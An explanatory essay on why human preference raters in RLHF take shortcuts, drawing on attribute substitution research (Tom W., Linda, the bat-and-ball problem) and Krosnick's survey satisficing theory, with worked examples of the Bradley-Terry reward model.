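# Attribute substitution and survey satisficing as explanations of annotator shortcuts

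## What does a preference rater do, and how is it like answering a survey?

Preference raters, also called annotators or labelers, are people whom AI developers pay to compare or score the responses of AI systems. A rater typically reads a user's request and two candidate responses, then records which response is better as a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train language models to give responses that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

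Deciding which of two long answers is more helpful is often hard. It can take subject knowledge, fact-checking and a lot of reading, and raters' labels often reflect something easier to judge. Two older theories could explain why. According to attribute substitution, a theory from the psychology of judgment, people answer an easier question in place of the hard one, usually without noticing. According to satisficing, a theory from survey methodology (the study of how to get accurate data by asking people questions), respondents put in less effort when a task is hard and their ability or motivation is low. Both theories concern how people get from a question to an answer, so it helps to look first at how a rater does this.

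### The comparison task

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger open collections of preference labels, published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of responses to over 40,000 prompts. The conversation before the responses averages about 2,600 characters and each response about 1,700, so a typical item is roughly a thousand words long. The rater then picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justifies the choice in one or two sentences. There is no option for a tie, but a rater can declare both responses invalid. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use a language model.

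Under NVIDIA's guidelines, raters should choose between responses by overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length and complexity of language should normally count only as tie-breakers. Raters should also weigh errors by their importance instead of counting them. If the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names the wrong team but gets the date and city right.

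Other developers have left more to the rater. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked workers to choose the "more helpful and honest" response and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. These workers also wrote the user's side of the conversation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT model worked largely on prompts that customers had written, so they had to infer what a stranger had wanted. They ranked four to nine responses at a time. The wording of the question still varies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. A person could reasonably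 find one response more helpful in general and still prefer to receive the other.

In an invented example, a user writes that their bread dough is not rising and their kitchen is cold. Response A is 300 words long, with headings and numbered steps, and advises dissolving fresh yeast in water at 70 °C, which would kill it. Response B advises, in three plain sentences, moving the dough somewhere warm and giving it more time. The rater must pick the more helpful response. A careful rater who knows about yeast picks B, and the label is "B preferred to A".

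### From labels to a trained system

A reward model is a model that learns from such labels to predict which responses people will prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. To connect these numbers to the raters' choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a model of how the labeler's answers come about:

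P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 2. The difference r_A − r_B is −1, and the sigmoid of −1 is about 0.27, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A about 27% of the time and B about 73%. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give the response with the higher reward about 95%. Rewards of 101 and 102 would lead to the same prediction as 1 and 2, because the formula uses only the difference.

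In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the labels and looking for rewards that make them probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked B in the bread example, the loss is about 0.31 and training widens the gap between the two rewards a little. If the rater picked A, the loss is about 1.31 and training pushes them in the other direction, nearly three times as hard. A label that contradicts the current rewards therefore has more influence than one that confirms them, whether or not the rater had good grounds for it.

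In the next stage, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. OpenAI also applied a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model replaced the raters, and its only information about their preferences came from the earlier labels.

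*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind Bradley-Terry: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two rewards affects the choice, and it doesn't matter which annotator is judging. Each can fail. For example, a rater might prefer response A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that even before the formula applies, RLHF assumes that the rater has a preference to report and that the task captures it.

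Bradley-Terry expects raters to mistakenly pick the lower-reward response some of the time, often when two responses are close in quality and rarely when they are far apart. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that Christiano and colleagues, in an early RLHF experiment in 2017, also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, without explaining why they chose 10%. With that allowance, the chance of picking B in the bread example drops from 73% to 71%. This accounts for a rater who occasionally clicks at random, but not for one who consistently favors, say, numbered steps, because neither version of the formula has a separate term for such a bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly calls Bradley-Terry a local approximation because real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, the task instructions and the rater's expertise.

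### The four steps of answering

Survey methodologists have spent decades studying how people get from a question to an answer. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, described four stages in answering an attitude question: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgment from them, and selecting a response. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply these stages to labelers and call them comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. People can return to an earlier stage, for instance when the response options make them reconsider what the question meant.

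For the bread rater, comprehension means reading the prompt and working out what "more helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Guidelines can specify the intended meaning, but they only help raters who read them, and it is quicker to rely on the everyday sense of the word. Similarly, survey respondents in the studies that Eckman and colleagues review tended not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they believed they already understood the concept.

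For a survey respondent, retrieval mostly means searching memory. A rater has most of the material on the screen, so retrieval also includes reading both responses to the end, as well as recalling or looking up what yeast can tolerate. It probably takes the most effort of the four steps and is the easiest to trim. A rater can skim, read A and glance at B, or leave the water temperature unchecked. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They found that the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, which one click would have revealed, though some workers may have clicked and preferred the response anyway. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe retrieval as a kind of sampling that over-represents whatever is most accessible. In the bread example, a rater can see the headings and numbered steps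 at a glance but has to recall or look up the heat tolerance of yeast.

In the integration step, the rater weighs the qualities of each response. Response A is fuller and better organized, but B is correct, so the rater has to decide how much each quality matters to the overall verdict. Judging by a single conspicuous quality takes less effort. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected that in survey interviews, where interest is low and time is short, respondents would likewise give the salient dimensions of a judgment more weight than they deserve.

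The rater's last step is to map the verdict onto an option, here "slightly better", "better" or "much better". A rater can save effort by habitually choosing the same option. Even careful raters who feel equally strongly may choose different options. In NVIDIA's data, the combined labels from one vendor's raters clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those from a second vendor's raters clustered near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, but also that the second vendor's prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality.

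The four steps describe what a thorough answer requires, but they do not explain why someone would give a less thorough one. Tourangeau (2018) acknowledges this in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* and credits the satisficing model with adding the role of motivation.

### Labeling compared with surveys

A labeling screen looks a lot like a web survey. Both present questions with fixed answer options, and people complete them without an interviewer. The questions in both can be about facts or opinions. In a position paper, Eckman and colleagues argue from these similarities that what survey researchers know about careless or distorted answers should help explain labels too. They present many of their claims about labelers as hypotheses, some of which were untested at the time. How far the analogy holds depends on the differences between the two tasks, several of which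 are large.

Surveys usually ask people about themselves, while labelers judge an object outside themselves. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the contrast in terms of measurement error. In the standard survey model, an observed answer equals the person's true value plus an error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another. In labeling, the true value belongs to the item, and the model becomes

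Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t, and μ_j is the item's true label. The other terms are errors: β_j comes from the difficulty of the item, ρ_i from the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ_ijt from passing circumstances such as tiredness or distraction.

Preference rating fits neither model neatly, because a single label can mix two kinds of judgment. Some judgments concern facts that don't depend on the rater, such as whether water at 70 °C kills yeast. A developer can check a label against such a fact, but a pollster can't check an opinion that way. Other judgments, such as whether three plain sentences are more pleasant to read than a page of headings, are closer to survey answers because the true value depends on the person. Chew and colleagues extend their model to tasks where the right label differs between annotators.

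The purposes also differ. A pollster wants to estimate a fact about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance. A developer wants patterns that will predict labels for unrated responses. No single label therefore has to reflect what the public thinks, although Eckman and colleagues argue that the labels taken together should.

Rating is also more repetitive than answering a survey. A labeler answers the same question about one item after another, often until they choose to stop, whereas a survey asks many different questions and ends when they run out. In Anthropic's project, about 20 prolific workers accounted for around 80% of the data at the point when the researchers singled them out, and the finished datasets held more than 160,000 comparisons, which implies thousands per person. NVIDIA's published comparisons, by contrast, average only about 20 to 30 judgments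 per rater. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, suggest that repetition can make annotators even more prone than survey respondents to problems such as satisficing. Practice could also make them more accurate, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the task.

Labeling is also a job, whereas few people answer surveys for a living, though some surveys pay a small incentive. Anthropic recruited raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers are paid by the task, and Upwork, where clients can easily pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations with hourly pay, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied most of it. A survey respondent who hurries saves a few minutes, while a rater paid by the task earns more per hour but risks losing the work if the client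 notices. Anthropic banned a small number of workers for very poor data.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut, in the neutral sense, is a label produced by a process other than the judgment requested. The term implies nothing about the rater's honesty or whether the label is correct. Someone who picks response B in the bread example because it is shorter, without reading either response, has taken a shortcut and given the right answer. If the longer response is better in 70 pairs out of 100, a rater who always picks the longer one will produce 70 correct labels without considering helpfulness. A conscientious rater who has never baked may work through all four steps, miss the problem with the water and wrongly choose A.

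Whether a choice counts as a shortcut also depends on the instructions. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, raters who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, so a rater who goes by length then is following instructions. The same choice would be a shortcut if the rater had never compared the responses on anything else. Agreement between raters doesn't show that they judged carefully either, because two raters who both went by length alone would agree on nearly every pair. By comparison, the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

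## What is attribute substitution, and how is it tested?

A rater who always picks the longer response may have decided to save time, or may sincerely believe that longer responses are more helpful. Attribute substitution could explain that belief. Psychologists developed the theory to explain errors in judging probability, and they have tested it mainly with short written problems.

### The definition and its conditions

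In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that people use to judge uncertain events, but they did not define "heuristic". Kahneman and Frederick (2002) defined it in *Representativeness Revisited*, and Kahneman (2002) restated the definition in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, his Nobel Prize lecture. A person judges by a heuristic when they assess one attribute of an object (the target attribute) by substituting a related attribute that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute).

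Suppose someone has to say what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few people know the figure, but many can tell at once whether examples of quick breakups come to mind, and they may answer on that basis. They still have to translate that impression into a percentage, much as jurors, in Kahneman's example, translate their outrage into a dollar amount of punitive damages. The result is a percentage, as the question requires, even though it came from the wrong attribute, so neither the person nor the researcher can detect the substitution from the answer alone.

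One of the three conditions for substitution is that the target attribute is hard to access. People don't need a substitute when they can recall the answer directly, as with their own birthday, or feel it, as with thirst.

A related attribute also has to come to mind easily. Some attributes nearly always do, because people register them without trying: size, distance, similarity, whether a thing is good or bad, and how easily they can take it in. Others come to mind easily only for a while, after something has brought them up. Experience also affects which attributes are accessible. Kahneman describes a drawing in which two horses are the same size on the page but look different sizes because of the perspective. Most people who try to report the size on the page report the apparent size of the animal instead. Painters and experienced photographers do better, because they have learned to see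 the flat image.

Finally, the person must fail to reject the intuitive answer. Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, effortful thinking ("System 2"), which includes monitoring intuitive answers. This monitoring is usually lax. It gets worse when people are under time pressure, doing a second task, working at a time of day that doesn't suit them, or in a good mood. It works better in people who are more intelligent, enjoy thinking, or have some statistical training.

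At least one proposed way of triggering the monitoring has failed to replicate. In a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues with 41 people, those who read logic puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved 64% of the moderately difficult ones, compared with 42% for those with an easy font, perhaps because the strain made them more careful. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a project that re-ran published studies at many sites. Among 2,580 laboratory participants, those with the hard font solved an average of 1.10 puzzles, and those with the easy font solved 1.13.

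The theory would be circular if the only evidence that an attribute was accessible were that people seemed to have used it. Kahneman proposes independent checks, such as whether judging a less accessible attribute takes longer and suffers more while people hold a string of digits in memory. But he concedes that there is no general theory of accessibility and no finite list of heuristic attributes, so a researcher has to guess which attribute people are using and then test that guess. If the test fails, people may still have substituted another attribute that nobody measured.

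The definition leaves out anchoring, one of the original three heuristics along with availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) and representativeness (judging by similarity to a typical case). In a typical anchoring problem, people consider whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 km and then estimate its length. Their estimates drift toward 5,000 km, but they are still judging length. The question made one value of the target attribute more accessible without substituting another attribute. Kahneman does expect anchoring to affect how people correct their intuitive answers. When they notice a problem with an answer, they tend to adjust from it, usually not far enough, so the corrected judgment often still shows the influence of the heuristic attribute.

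### Tom W. and Linda

People who substitute without noticing cannot report it, so asking them how they reached an answer doesn't help much. Kahneman and Frederick called one indirect test the "heuristic elicitation design." One group judges the target attribute, a different group judges the suspected heuristic attribute, and the researcher compares the two sets of judgments. Because no participant makes both judgments, none can adjust one to match the other or deliberately make them differ.

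Kahneman and Tversky had already run such a test in 1973. It used a list of nine fields of graduate study and a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent but uncreative, orderly, fond of corny puns and science fiction, and not much interested in other people. One group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated base rates by judging how many graduate students each field had. A third group, of psychology graduate students at major universities, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each. The researchers told this third group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using personality tests of doubtful validity.

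With such poor evidence about Tom, it is sensible to rely mainly on the size of the fields. The researchers wrote the sketch to resemble students in the small fields, so that ranking by size would differ greatly from ranking by similarity. The correlation between the similarity rankings and the estimated base rates was −.65. Participants' probability rankings would therefore correlate negatively with similarity if they relied on base rates, and almost perfectly with it if they substituted similarity for probability. Kahneman reports a correlation of .97.

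These two figures also limit how far the probability rankings could have followed base rates. Among any three sets of scores, two of the correlations put bounds on the third. Writing S for similarity, B for estimated base rates and P for judged probability:

r_PB lies within r_SP × r_SB ± √[(1 − r_SP²)(1 − r_SB²)]

Putting in .97 and −.65 gives −.63 ± .18, so the correlation between judged probability and estimated base rates must have been between about −.82 and −.45. On the whole, participants ranked Tom as more likely to be in fields with fewer students, which is worse than ignoring field size. If the sketch had described someone typical of the large fields, both explanations would have predicted a high positive correlation, and the experiment could not have distinguished between them.

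The .97 is a correlation between group averages, though, and averages can hide a minority. Suppose four-fifths of the participants had ranked purely by similarity and one-fifth purely by base rates. If the two kinds of ranking were equally spread out, the averaged probability ranking would still correlate at about .98 with similarity. The same would be true if every participant had given similarity four times the weight of base rates. The correlation does establish that similarity dominated, but Kahneman's conclusion that almost none of the participants thought of using base rates goes somewhat beyond what it can establish alone.

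The other well-known case concerns Linda, a fictitious 31-year-old who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. Participants ranked eight descriptions of her present life, either by how well she fitted them or by how probable they were. The two that mattered were "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". The longer description may fit Linda better, but it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

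Across the eight descriptions, the average rankings for fit and for probability correlated at .99. In the group judging fit, 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", as did 89% of the group judging probability. Base rates cannot explain the 89%, because there are more bank tellers than feminist bank tellers, and anyone relying on those numbers would have reversed the ranking. Judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is an error whatever one believes about her, because the second group includes the first, whereas in the Tom W. problem one can argue about how much weight a dubious personality sketch deserves.

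A correlation near 1 is much weaker evidence of substitution when the suspected heuristic attribute is also a good reason for the answer. In a study by Tversky and Koehler, participants judged the probability that the home team would win each of 20 basketball games and later rated the strength of the teams. The correlation was again .99. But stronger teams win more often, so a careful forecaster would also rely heavily on strength. The design can identify substitution only when the heuristic and target attributes would lead to different answers, and researchers usually have to construct such cases.

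Another way to test for substitution is to change something that should affect the target attribute but not the heuristic one. Kahneman cites a survey on preventing the deaths of migratory birds, in which households offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents seem to have put a price on how they felt about a typical drowning bird, which does not depend on the number of birds. In an experiment by Hsee, people priced dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of them broken. People who saw only one set offered an average of $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, as if they were judging the average quality of the pieces instead of the total value. People who saw both sets consistently offered more for the larger one. Comparing options side by side can thus remove a substitution, at least when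 it makes the relevant rule obvious, as it did here by showing that the larger set contained everything in the smaller one.

### The dating question

In these studies, the heuristic attribute was accessible because of what the participants were judging. *Priming and communication* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1988) became the standard example of a heuristic attribute made accessible by the questionnaire. Students were asked how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the last month. The correlation between their answers was negligible when the happiness question came first and .66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman's interpretation was that the dating question brought up a feeling about that part of life, which students then used to answer the harder question about happiness. He took this result and a similar one about marriage as a sign that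 people often improvise such substitutions.

The change in the correlation shows that question order affected the answers, since the students' lives did not depend on which form they received. It is less clear that students judged their dating instead of their life satisfaction. They might have considered their lives as a whole but given dating too much weight, which would also raise the correlation.

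In the similar study, Schwarz, Strack and Mai reported in 1991 that asking about a specific part of life, such as a marriage or relationship, before asking about life in general strengthened the correlation between the two answers. FORRT's entry on *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, part of a catalog of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the finding, a failed replication by Klein and colleagues. The effect size is q, the difference between two correlations after a transformation that makes such differences comparable. The original q was 0.48, about what a rise from .30 to .66 would produce. In the replication it was −0.07, a very small effect in the opposite direction.

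That replication was of the marriage study, not the dating study, but the two share the same logic and method. A 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi also found that earlier questions have only a small and inconsistent effect on ratings of well-being, according to Replication Index, a blog critical of this research. People may have a clearer sense of their life satisfaction than the dating study suggested, which would make the target attribute more accessible than it seemed. Either way, the claim that a preceding question readily creates a substitution now looks doubtful. The Tom W. and Linda results are unaffected because they don't depend on question order.

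### Substitution or a different reading of the question?

Perhaps the participants answered the question they thought they had been asked. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, or in keeping with the rest of the story. Someone who reads it that way and ranks the feminist bank teller higher has made no mistake. The dating study may have a similar explanation. Strack, Martin and Schwarz concluded that whether people use what an earlier question has brought to mind depends on conversational norms described by the philosopher H. P. Grice, one of which is not to repeat what the listener already knows. A student who has just reported on dating and sees the two questions as one conversation may take "life in general" to mean everything apart from dating.

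Kahneman accepts that people can interpret a question as a different one. He writes that it is reasonable, for example, to understand a question about who will win a basketball game as a question about which team is stronger. But he doubts that this happens in general. If interpretation alone explained the correlations of .97 and .99, educated people would need a concept of probability almost identical to similarity, and people looking at the drawing of the horses would have to be unable to tell the size of a picture from the size of an animal. He thinks it more plausible that people understand the question, but an answer to a related one comes to mind and seems close enough to give.

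Some evidence about what changes people's answers supports this reply. Statistically sophisticated people make the error in the Linda problem when the two critical descriptions sit in a longer list, but their error rate drops dramatically when the problem contains only those two, so that the logical relation between them is easy to see. People without statistical training still often get this shorter version wrong. If the sophisticated group had sincerely taken "probable" to mean "fitting", they would have little reason to change their minds on noticing that one description includes the other. Agnoli and Krantz found that a short training in the logic of sets also improved performance.

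Other results fit either account. Zukier and Pepitone found that people used base rates more when told to think like statisticians than when told to think like psychologists. The instruction may have reminded them of a rule they already accepted, or it may have clarified what the experimenter was asking. The distinction matters for improving answers because clearer wording should correct a misreading, but someone who understands the question and substitutes anyway needs a reason to check their answer.

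### Do people notice?

Kahneman calls substitution a silent process. The heuristic attribute is relevant to the question, and its value comes to mind easily and with high confidence, so people have little reason to doubt it. Most research on whether they doubt it has used an arithmetic problem devised by Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

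When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Half of the Princeton students sampled (47 of 93) got it wrong, as did 56% of a University of Michigan sample (164 of 293), though all of them could have checked their answer in a few seconds. On the substitution account, they replaced "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" with the simpler "the bat costs $1.00".

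De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, asked whether people who make this error sense that something is wrong. They gave participants the standard problem and a control version that stated the price of the more expensive item, so that subtraction gave the right answer. Participants rated their confidence after each problem. Those who made the error on the standard problem were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control. If they had replaced the hard problem with the easy one without noticing, they should have been equally confident in both answers.

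So the substitution does not go entirely unnoticed. But participants can feel less confident without knowing that they have answered an easier question. The phrase "more than the ball" also makes the standard problem harder to read, and some of the lost confidence may come from that rather than from doubt about the answer. The participants still gave the wrong answer, so any doubt they had was not enough to make them work it out again.

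Meyer and Frederick (2023) then studied what happens when the wording of a problem prompts people to doubt their answer. They ran 59 studies with about 72,000 participants, most of them on the bat-and-ball problem and its variants. *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes two versions in which the bat and ball cost $110 together and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. In one, the problem ended with a suggestion to consider whether the answer could be $5, and most people still answered $10. In the other, the text gave the answer as $5 and told participants to enter the number 5, and 23% still got it wrong.

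In another procedure, people who answered 10 cents learned that this was wrong and could try again. Meyer and Frederick called respondents "reflective" if they solved the problem the first time, "careless" if they changed their answer to 5 cents after the hint, and "hopeless" if they could not or would not find the right answer even then. According to the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents after being told it was wrong. Many kept their answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it, especially if the answer was approximately correct.

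These results are hard to reconcile with one part of the theory. Kahneman held that people who notice they have answered a different question will modify or abandon the intuitive answer, and that a rule they accept will override an intuition if it comes to mind early enough. This describes the careless group well, but the hopeless group kept the intuitive answer even with the warning, and sometimes the arithmetic, in front of them. Lax monitoring can't fully explain their answers, because someone else had already drawn their attention to the error.

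How much the 10-cent answer has to do with attribute substitution depends on how people reach it. Byrd reports evidence from Meyer and Frederick that most people who give this answer subtract $1.00 from $1.10, and that they often know they did so. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which presents a model for telling intuitive from analytic judgments by their pattern of errors, reaches a similar view. Intuitive estimates normally scatter around a value, whereas the wrong answers to this problem are nearly all exactly 10 cents. That looks more like correct arithmetic on the wrong problem than an impression mapped onto a scale.

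If so, the bat-and-ball findings are only indirect evidence about cases like Linda. A person can know that they subtracted and still not realize that the subtraction answers a different question. The Linda problem involves no calculation to remember, only a sense that one description fits, and no check as simple as adding two prices will show that the answer is wrong. Kahneman suggested that people may have even less reason to question their judgment in such cases than in the bat-and-ball problem.

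Some of the wrong answers may not reflect reasoning at all. A Marginal Revolution post suggests a version that pays for correct answers, since some participants may have been joking, but says this probably doesn't explain the results. A compelling intuition is least plausible as an explanation for the 23% who failed to enter a number that the text had just given them. Anyone who had read that far only needed to copy a digit, so some of them had probably stopped reading.

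## What is survey satisficing, and how well has the theory held up in surveys?

Survey methodologists have long worried about respondents who put too little effort into a question to answer it well, for example by not reading to the end. Satisficing theory describes when people are likely to do this and how it affects their answers.

### From Simon to Krosnick

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often stop searching when they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A homeowner satisfices by accepting the first offer above a minimum price, rather than trying to optimize by waiting to compare every possible offer.

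In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied the idea to survey answers. They pointed out that surveys demand a lot of mental effort for little apparent reward. A respondent may have to count last year's visits to the doctor, give opinions on a series of political controversies, and sum up their life's highs and lows in a single rating. Some people make the effort because they enjoy the challenge, want to express themselves, or hope to help the government make better decisions. But Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many people satisfy these wishes early in the interview, then grow tired or bored as the questions continue.

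Krosnick developed the theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), which divides satisficing into a weak and a strong form. Krosnick's later review, *Survey Research* (1999), describes a continuum of how thoroughly people carry out the four steps of answering. Optimizing, at one end, means carrying out every step with full effort. In weak satisficing, people carry out every step but take less care, for instance by recalling fewer considerations or settling for the first acceptable option. In strong satisficing, at the other end, people read the question superficially, skip retrieval and judgment, and give an answer that merely looks reasonable. If nothing in the wording suggests such an answer, they choose arbitrarily.

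Suppose an interviewer asks whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem facing the country. An optimizing respondent weighs what they know about both and chooses unemployment. A weak satisficer remembers a factory closure, decides that unemployment is serious enough, and gives crime little thought. A strong satisficer says "unemployment" without thinking about either. All three give the same answer, so a researcher usually has to look for satisficing in patterns across many answers or many people.

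### The response patterns

Krosnick linked six response patterns to satisficing.

| Response pattern | Form | Survey example |
|---|---|---|
| Response order effect | Weak | Choosing the first problem on a list that seems serious |
| Acquiescence (agreeing with whatever a question asserts) | Weak | Agreeing with both "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing" |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | Saying that immigration rules should stay as they are, without considering the rules |
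| Non-differentiation, or straightlining | Strong | Rating equality, freedom and happiness all "very important" to save the effort of comparing them |
| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Declining to give a view on a tax proposal when a little thought would produce one |
| Mental coin-flipping | Strong | Picking one of the listed answers at random |

The division is not strict. Someone who agrees with a statement out of politeness, without considering it at all, is acquiescing through strong satisficing.

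Response order effects had puzzled researchers because respondents favored the options at the start of a list in some experiments and those at the end in others, while in many the order made no difference. Krosnick explained these mixed results by how people receive the options. When people read a list, they start at the top and tend to look for reasons in favor of each option. Questionnaires mostly offer reasonable options, so people soon find a reason to choose an early one, and a weak satisficer can stop there. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, each new option interrupts respondents' thinking about the one before, and the last is still fresh in their minds when they answer.

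The earlier experiments fit this account well for questions with distinct categories. In the studies Krosnick reviewed, every order effect with written options favored the early ones, and nearly every effect with spoken options favored the late ones. On rating scales, however, early options had the advantage even in two studies that presented the scales orally.

Response order effects can be large. In 1984, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running American household survey, showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. When "has good manners" headed the list, 26% chose it, compared with 10% when it came last. Order seems to matter much less when people hear only two options. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 experiments from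 Gallup telephone surveys. On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points by coming last instead of first. Only 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant advantage for the last option, and 2% showed one for the first.

Krosnick also estimated the size of acquiescence by averaging over seven studies, and found that 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reverse, while 10% disagreed with both. If people were making random mistakes, the two figures should be similar. On the satisficing account, people usually begin by looking for reasons to agree, and some tire before they get to reasons to disagree. Psychologists have more often attributed acquiescence to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference toward interviewers of higher social status. Krosnick argues that neither explains why people acquiesce more when they are tired or the questions are hard.

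Krosnick and Alwin's 1987 paper studied non-differentiation, which means giving the same rating to all or nearly all items. In the 1980 General Social Survey, 468 people rated the importance of the same 13 qualities in a child, from "extremely important" to "not important at all". About 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 11% gave the same rating to all but one or two. Less educated people differentiated less, as Krosnick and Alwin had predicted. They also expected parents to differentiate more than people without children, because the topic should matter more to parents, but found no such difference.

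### Three causes and a ratio

In Krosnick's theory, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. The task is harder when the question is difficult to interpret, the relevant information is difficult to retrieve, the interviewer speaks quickly, or there are distractions. Ability includes skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and having already formed an opinion on it. Motivation depends on whether respondents enjoy thinking, care about the topic, believe the survey will be useful, and are not yet tired.

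Krosnick combined the three causes in a ratio, which Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write as follows:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

The terms a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights for the three factors. If each weight is 1 and a question has a difficulty of 4 for someone whose ability and motivation are both 2, the ratio is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1. Halving either ability or motivation raises the ratio to 2, and halving both raises it to 4. If the two effects were additive, halving both would raise it only to 3.

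The ratio also implies that difficulty matters most for people with low ability and motivation. If the difficulty doubles from 4 to 8, the ratio rises by 1 for the original respondent but by 4 for someone with half the ability and half the motivation. Researchers call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A main effect is a factor's average effect across all levels of the other factors.

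The ratio can exceed 1, so it cannot be a literal probability, despite the p. It is also undefined for someone with zero motivation. Ability and motivation have no natural units, so the numbers in the example are arbitrary. If the weights are ordinary multipliers, they collapse into a single constant, a₁ / (a₂ × a₃), and data cannot reveal their separate sizes. The formula is therefore only a qualitative claim about the direction of each effect and how the factors combine. Krosnick was tentative about how they combine, allowing that the effects might add up but thinking it more likely that they multiply.

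Testing for multiplication is hard because two researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions, depending on whether they compare differences or ratios. Suppose 2% of able and motivated people satisfice, 4% of those low in either ability or motivation, and 8% of those low in both. Low ability then adds two percentage points among motivated people and four among unmotivated people, so a researcher who compares differences will find an interaction. But low ability doubles the rate in both groups, so a researcher who compares ratios will find none. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, compares ratios of odds and would find almost no interaction here.

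In one of the more informative tests, Holbrook and colleagues scored the difficulty of each Gallup question from 0 to 1, based on the number of sentences and the length of the sentences and words. Among people without a high school diploma, each 0.1 rise in difficulty was associated with an extra 2.8 percentage points in favor of the last option, compared with 2.1 points among high school graduates and only 0.1 points among people with some college education. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that ability and difficulty interact to produce response order effects.

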